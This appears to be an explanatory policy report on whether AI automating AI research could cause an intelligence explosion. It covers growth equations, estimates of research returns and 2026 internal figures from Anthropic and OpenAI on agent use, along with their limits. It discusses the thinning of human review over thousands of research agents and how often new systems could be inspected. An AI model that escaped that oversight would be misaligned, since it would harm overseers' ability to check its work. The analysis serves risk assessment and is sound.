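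A small error in the exponent *p* also makes a large difference to the predicted timing. The singularity comes after ten years if *p* is 1.1, and after three years and four months if *p* is 1.3. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are far too rough for anyone to determine which side of such a border a company is on.

When the exponent is below 1, each doubling in this model takes longer than the last. Researchers often say that the loop then "fizzles out", but even the lowest curve in the table rises 19-fold in four years, which most governments would find hard to deal with.

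### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models derive the exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth in a whole economy:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. The exponent *λ* accounts for people who work at the same time getting in each other's way or making the same discovery twice. If *λ* is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, any *β* above 0 makes the percentage growth rate fall as technology advances. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the population producing the ideas was also growing exponentially.

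AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Ord shows how recent papers put that into the equation. They let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power delivers. If a company devotes computing power *C* to research, its AI labour is *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

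If computing power stays roughly constant, this reduces to the simple equation with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. The exponent is above 1 when *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning that the benefit of extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't add human researchers. So research that would slow down with a fixed human staff might speed up once AI does all of it.

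Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run an AI research workforce of about 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that a language model produces). Chan and colleagues divide this by 500,000, which is roughly how many tokens models used on attempts lasting up to eight hours in one test of AI research skills. They say the result could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. They also assume that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. A company that used all this computing power for research would have none left for its customers.

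Papers on the subject use the letter *r* for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the returns to research, *λ*/*β*, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper that shaped much of the debate. Both quantities are 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but elsewhere they can be far apart. If *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2, the returns to research are 2 while the exponent is only 1.2. With *k* at 1, the singularity then comes after five years, but someone who mistook the 2 for the exponent would expect it after one year.

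### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion once AI had taken over all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When the returns to research are exactly 1, the larger workforce just offsets the greater difficulty of finding new ideas, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. The next doubling takes less time if the returns are above 1 and more time if they are below 1. Eth and Davidson argued that the returns could well be high enough for progress to accelerate.

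Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill re-examined the evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Epoch AI. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, which they measured by counting published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate, and the range that Ho and Whitfill considered 90 per cent likely, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended below 1, so they included both acceleration and slowdown.

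Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates are probably too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some apparent software gains may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the estimated returns.

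Ho and Whitfill measured effort differently, using OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold, and Ho and Whitfill estimated that software efficiency improved about threefold a year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, the returns are about 0.96. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, while the central estimates based on papers are above it.

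In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging the results for the three fields gave them a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The growth rate is ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

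If the doublings continued in the same way, software efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, so the model must fail by then. The tenfold speed-up comes less than two months earlier, and it requires software to become more than 350 times as efficient without running into any limit. The timing also depends on the starting pace. *From AGI to ASI* cites estimates of software progress from about threefold to sixfold a year, and a doubling every four and a half months is at the top of that range. At threefold a year, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

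The value of *λ*, 1.40, is also odd, because *λ* is normally 1 or below in Jones's equation. It is supposed to represent duplicated effort, which means that doubling the number of researchers should less than double the speed of progress. At 1.40, doubling them would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The high value may come from counting papers instead of people. If *λ* were 1 and the returns to research were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

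These corrections lengthen the estimate from 17 months to two years or a little more, which would make little difference to a government. Returns below 1 would change the result completely, because the growth rate would then fall from the start. The evidence that returns are above 1 is therefore much more important than the exact estimate, and that evidence is weak.

The papers also draw on less independent evidence than their number suggests. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added to the model the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research and the distance to the limits of what software can do. They guess that an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. But they acknowledge that their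 paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's paper count follows the earlier method, and Chan and colleagues took their figures from Ho and Whitfill. Eth and Davidson are also among Chan's co-authors. The teams mostly reworked similar data, so a minister who received all of these papers might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

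### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the simple equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation, and that a small change removes it:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* · log(*A*)

Here the percentage growth rate is the logarithm of capability, which rises slowly as capability grows. If capability starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. It still never becomes infinite at a finite date. The doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long.

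Growth of this kind could occur if the number of AI researchers rose with *A* and each of them also became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Kurzweil justified the equation in the same way, and he thought that long-run data already showed this faster-than-exponential growth. He also preferred the equation because it avoids a singularity, as he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that growth would have to fall within a narrow range to follow such a curve, and that duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily push it outside that range.

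His stronger argument is that each round of improvement takes time. The simple equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the improvement per round, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

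Suppose that capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of current capability. Capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If the same growth were continuous, capability would reach infinity in the time of the first round. With separate rounds, capability still grows very fast but stays finite.

For a singularity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, even a fixed gain per round adds up to infinity within a finite time. The size of the improvements matters much less than most discussions of an intelligence explosion suggest.

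In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose that AI does the research behind faster chips, and that the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, the chips' speed is infinite. But suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long. The chips are then 32 times as fast after four years, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months.

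Ord thinks that a real intelligence explosion could go through similar phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would get shorter and growth would become super-exponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than at the start. It would then slow as AI approached some limit, making the whole curve an S-curve. Progress could stop well short of perfect intelligence, at the best that current chips or neural networks can do, or earlier for lack of training data.

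Rising growth rates do not show that a singularity is coming. If a measure of capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year. But it would still be finite, however long this pattern continued.

Even an infinite time horizon may be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord points out that the time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability and which becomes infinite when a machine stops making mistakes. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas.

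A change of scale can also change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs seem to improve linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players' strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking a logarithm cannot remove a singularity, though, because if a quantity rises without limit in a finite time, so does its logarithm.

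Ord does not conclude that a loop without a singularity is safe. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve. Progress that would have taken people alone ten years would take one. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every three weeks, and a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace. This could happen even if growth were linear. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, where today's AI companies had a tenth of their researchers or the researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically.

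### Scarce computing power

The calculation by Chan and colleagues leaves out computing power for experiments. AI researchers can produce ideas easily, but a company usually has to train models to find out which ideas work. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments does not, many of them will have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

Ho and Whitfill work through a version in which labour and computing can partly replace each other. They assume computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, based on its estimated share of companies' research spending. Doubling AI labour while computing stays fixed then raises total research effort by only 26 per cent. This divides the returns to research by three, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become about 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Only the top of the range for language models,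 3.21, would remain above the threshold, at 1.07.

In the strictest version, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing for experiments, and nothing can replace it. Adding AI researchers then has almost no effect, however high the returns would otherwise be.

More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment, but companies also use their efficiency gains to train larger models. If an experiment must be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve, experiments grow along with the models and the shortage of computing power remains. Chan and colleagues concede that, in that case, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

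They reply that experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might become better at this. It might also find methods that need less computing, or improvements that require no experiments. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this, for example by randomly giving research teams different computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. However, checking whether a result holds at the largest scale requires enough computing for one of the largest training runs, which very few organisations have.

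A shortage of computing could prevent an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. But companies keep buying more chips, and any growth in computing adds to what the software achieves. Progress could therefore be very fast even with returns of 0.5, but it would depend on continued spending, which governments and investors can see and influence.

Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Training models on their own answers eases the shortage in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. It may also help in AI research, since an AI agent can change a training program and soon see whether it runs better. In biology an experiment may take months, so an explosion that began in software might leave AI's abilities in other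 sciences well behind.

### Training time and tasks that resist automation

A large training run can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run, the cycle of AI improving AI could repeat at most four times a year. Chan and colleagues reply that companies can improve an existing model several times without repeating its main training, and that more efficient training shortens each run. They have no direct evidence of how much either would help.

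Ord is doubtful about relying on the fastest loops. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, and then do it again. But the underlying model stays the same, so the gains would probably run out soon. Designing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. Short loops can repeat more often, but they improve only some of the things that make AI better at research.

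In Jones's equation, a sudden, enormous increase in the number of researchers produces an equally sudden burst of progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones designed the equation for an economy in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold within a few years.

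More researchers may also be a poor substitute for more capable ones. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably contribute very little to research. But if a single exceptional researcher can do what thousands of ordinary ones cannot, more capable AI could matter much more than the mathematical model allows. Accounting for ability could therefore make the predicted feedback loop either weaker or stronger.

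Some tasks may be impossible to automate. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. With 99 per cent automated, the limit would be a hundred times. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of work left to people has to keep shrinking. The last few tasks, perhaps choosing research goals or approving an expensive training run, can affect the pace of research more than all the others combined.

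Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, who modelled research on both software and hardware. They found that explosive growth is mathematically possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough in both. But we don't know which tasks will be hard to automate. Even a ceiling of ten times today's speed would not be very reassuring, since that is the speed-up in Ord's example.

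### The few quantities that decide the outcome

A minister can follow the main arguments without solving the equations, because most of the quantities have an ordinary meaning. The most important is how much further progress an improvement in AI brings, which an adviser can explain using doubling times. If the last three doublings took nine, eight and then seven months, growth is speeding up. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth is slowing down, even if the totals look impressive. The minister should then ask what else changed. If companies also tripled their computing power every year, shorter doubling times do not show that AI caused the speed-up.

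The generation time also determines how many inspections a government would need if it wanted to check every new system before that system helps to build the next. A generation time of three months means four inspections a year, and a generation time of one week means 52. For an inspector, the generation time matters much more than whether the curve has a singularity.

The minister would also want to know how heavily progress depends on things that are hard to multiply, such as chips and human decisions, and how much room for improvement remains. A loop with high returns may end after a modest gain if it is already close to a limit. Progress could go much further with lower returns and a distant limit, but it would take longer, leaving more time to respond.

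Ord shows that even good measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. Returns that look weak now could grow stronger later, or strong ones could weaken. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and would also look at whether returns are rising and how much shorter the rounds could get.

*From AGI to ASI* warns that margins of error widen so quickly under this kind of growth that a median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers. Suppose three experts each believed in a different curve from the table. Their median forecast for the fourth year would be 55, even though one of them expected 3,125. Their average would be about 1,066, which none of them expected. A minister would learn more from seeing all three forecasts and asking each expert what early evidence would change their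 mind.

Some of that evidence exists only inside AI companies. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, both for a model's main training and for the later stage, when it learns from tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot properly estimate the returns to research, or tell whether a shortage of computing would keep those returns below 1.

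## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published detailed internal figures on how they use AI in their own research. Most of these figures measure how much code AI writes, how many tasks it handles or how long it runs. They are only indirect evidence of whether better models arrive sooner as a result.

### Code and tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The company counts only lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. This method probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools generate some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per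 cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

Most of the code Claude writes is in addition to what engineers produced before, so its share of the code doesn't show that it now does four-fifths of the work they used to do. Code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If an engineer's 2024 output is one unit, Claude writes at least 6.4 of today's eight units. At most one of those can replace code the engineer used to write, so at least 5.4 are extra.

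Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company did not save four years. The volume of code has also grown rapidly elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. Programmers are probably not producing 14 times as much useful software.

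Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, counts tasks instead of lines of code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent.

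IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, which means Anthropic used its own product to grade that product's work. The index also depends on a cut-off between "collaborates" and "leads". A modest improvement in Claude could move many kinds of task past that cut-off at once, so the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent does not mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

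Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs have not sped up by nearly as much. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all had the same task, and it shows that Claude became much better within a year at improving code towards a fixed, measurable goal.

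To test Claude's judgement in less clearly defined research, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Various Claude models were shown the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals of the best November 2025 model 51 per cent of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude had become better at spotting unproductive directions, but the test does not show that it generally chooses better than researchers.

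People who repeat these figures can easily leave out conditions like these. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the 64 per cent among the best evidence for acceleration, but doesn't mention that Anthropic had selected moments when people chose badly. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90 per cent, though the larger figure includes the smaller one. An official who relied on either account would overestimate Claude.

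### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour that people in the research organisation worked, up from less than one hour before June.

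eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea counts as much as one that finds a better way to train a model in the same time.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had grown a lot too, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Changes in technical support are more convincing evidence. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and a team that used to hold regular sessions to solve their problems has stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay. But high-level planning still makes up a tiny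 share of what agents write, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

The company also found that agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July 2026. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The futurist Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He notes that, without help, the agents succeeded only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. By his reading, they could do tasks of roughly 15 minutes unaided with 80 per cent reliability, and they did no better in July than on average over the whole period. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, to manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as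 long.

Naam acknowledges that the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's research tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. And researchers may step in because they want to change the plan, not because the agent has failed.

Naam argues that a fully autonomous loop would have to complete many research tasks in sequence, some of which take people weeks. If an agent had an 86 per cent chance of completing each 15 minutes of work without a mistake, and could not recover from any mistake, it would complete an eight-hour day less than 1 per cent of the time. This is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but it shows why an agent that works well for 15 minutes may still be far from running a research project.

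### From a share of the work to the speed of the whole

Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of a project's work ten times faster and the other 20 per cent takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, eight for the first part and 20 for the second, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

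The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The last two rows use the shares from Anthropic's index, but the speedups are invented because Anthropic has not published how much faster each kind of work became.

| Change in the work | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 80% ten times faster, 20% unchanged | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 80% instant, 20% unchanged | 20 | 5 times |
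| 80% ten times faster, 20% takes twice as long | 48 | 2.1 times |
| 26% ten times faster, 74% unchanged | 77 | 1.3 times |
| 26% ten times faster, 64% twice as fast, 10% unchanged | 45 | 2.2 times |

The remaining human work can also grow, as in the third row. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it. A company can avoid this bottleneck by having AI review code too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. If people had to read all 100,000, the agents would probably get much less done. Part of the speed-up therefore depends on how much human checking a company is willing to give up.

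Amdahl's law describes a single project, and researchers with time to spare can start others, as Anthropic expects. But more projects need more computing power for experiments. If computing has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, as in one calculation by Ho and Whitfill, making all the labour 3.6 times as productive would raise total effort by only about half.

Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in output in the March poll. With the same weighting, that would raise research effort about 1.6-fold. This may be why Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, according to the system card (a technical and safety report) for its September 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, nevertheless claims that progress has already sped up.

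If the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, that would be a 1.75-fold acceleration, which is enormous but would still fail Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration. Some of it may also come from growth in computing power instead of help from AI. A company also needs time to establish that an acceleration is sustained. If the pace of progress doubled and Anthropic waited a year to be sure, AI would have made what used to be two years of progress before anyone announced that the company had passed the test.

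### How much insiders can tell

People who work with AI can misjudge how much it helps them. In 2025 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but they had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

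The slowdown is out of date, since the developers used AI tools from early 2025. They also knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than most people. Their misjudgment still matters, because they had just done the work and were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR later ran a similar experiment with newer tools, and the results pointed towards a speed-up. But by then many developers did not want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they especially wanted its help with. METR therefore considered the estimates unreliable. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to measure what they would achieve without it.

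Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to two times. These are again people's own impressions, as is the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. The company cites METR's research as one reason to think its figure is somewhat too high. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by about half. An error of the same proportion would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but METR's result is a reason to treat Anthropic's figure with caution.

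Anthropic has also used its employees' impressions to argue that its models are not yet very capable. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

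METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get realistic answers from such surveys. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace the researchers, and that this would add to the danger.

The two surveys are consistent, because a tool can multiply an expert's output without being able to do a beginner's job unsupervised. But Anthropic used one to show how much AI was accelerating its work and the other to support a reassuring conclusion about risk. A regulator should be equally careful with both, especially because reports of fast progress impress investors and a finding of low risk can spare a company expensive precautions.

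### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, try to estimate the loop's strength from such figures. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

Their test multiplies the strengths of three links: the returns to research, how much better software improves the models, and how much better models add to research. The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1. For the first link, they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1. For the second, they estimate 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, the third link must then be at least 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make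 AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has measured that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If it gave them no benefit then and makes them four times as productive now, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9 per cent per point. At the test's 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

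The loop would then have a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. This calculation is rough, partly because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8. It also depends heavily on two uncertain inputs, the productivity gain and the yearly improvement in software. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of software progress that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the largest models' main training, to tenfold a year for all improvements combined. The table shows their formula's results for different inputs. A result of 1 means that the loop just sustains itself.

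| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | If AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | 2 times | 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The loop already sustains itself if both inputs have their highest values, but it has only about a tenth of the necessary strength if both have their lowest. The tenfold estimate may overstate the loop's strength, because research effort may have grown more than threefold over the same period, which would reduce the value of the first link. However, no outsider has the data to rule out the tenfold estimate.

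Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on the table's scale. The formula used by Cunningham and colleagues gives similar results with productivity gains like those at the lower end of METR's survey. Much of the apparent disagreement between Naam's estimate and their far less sceptical one could therefore come from how far one trusts Anthropic's employees.

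Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, and to progress very rapidly by the standards of other technologies. He doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects diminishing returns. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. The economist Noah Smith, who introduced Naam's essay on his own blog, is agnostic and notes that the case rests on many assumptions. Smith also questions how much the dispute matters in practice, since AI is improving very fast even without an intelligence explosion.

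A more serious objection to both estimates is that, if they rely on averages over a long period, they could understate recent gains. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold of 15, although the average would still be 9. Cunningham and colleagues think that the returns are in fact rising, and the rapid spread of agents at both companies in 2026 supports this. In a research note (METR, 2026), two of the economists, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

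An acceleration might also stop soon, because AI may improve some parts of model training and not others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient. Training as a whole then becomes just under twice as efficient, and further gains in that step add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". It could look like the start of an explosion until the gains available from the easy step were nearly used up. To judge whether an acceleration would last, someone would need to know which parts of the process were improving.

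An acceleration might also be real but limited to AI research, since AI needs only the abilities useful in that research to speed up its own development. A minister who watched employment and economic growth for warning signs could then miss the acceleration entirely, while one who saw only the companies' figures might expect the whole economy to transform much sooner than it would.

### What an outsider can check

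Outsiders can test the models that companies release and see whether scores are rising faster than before. They can also roughly track staff numbers, revenue and chip purchases. Working out how much of the progress came from better software is much harder, because researchers usually calculate this as whatever the growth in computing power does not explain. That requires knowing how much computing went into each model, and estimates of this have been uncertain since 2024. If a company used three times as much computing as outsiders assumed, they would overestimate its software improvement by a factor of three.

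One measure of software progress that doesn't depend on the companies is the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 on the same hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods made this training 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times faster each year. University researchers could repeat the measurement and see whether the pace was rising. But GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so the measurement could miss an acceleration from methods that mainly help large models.

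Outsiders cannot check most of the figures that directly concern AI speeding up AI research, and some would be hard to interpret even if they were accurate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but they found no public data on the size of the share. It could have grown from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which would hardly affect the pace of research, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would transform it.

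Like Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending. They also ask for the growth in software efficiency and for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces. The most informative evidence would come from randomised trials that measured how much a more capable model adds to research. A company could run one by giving some teams a newer model than others. Because such trials are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to find out whether people or computing power limit progress. Companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both, though this would again rely on insiders' impressions.

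OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to track their progress publicly. Anthropic plans to go further by admitting evaluators from several outside organisations, with access that Ghaffary describes as comparable to that of employees. These evaluators could check the R&D Automation Index by re-rating only a sample of its 15,000 tasks. If each task counts equally, a random sample of 400 would estimate the share that Claude leads to within about four percentage points. But even an exact share would not show how much faster the work had become. To measure the speedup, the evaluators would need to see how long comparable projects took before and after AI took over part of the work, including projects that failed.

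## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

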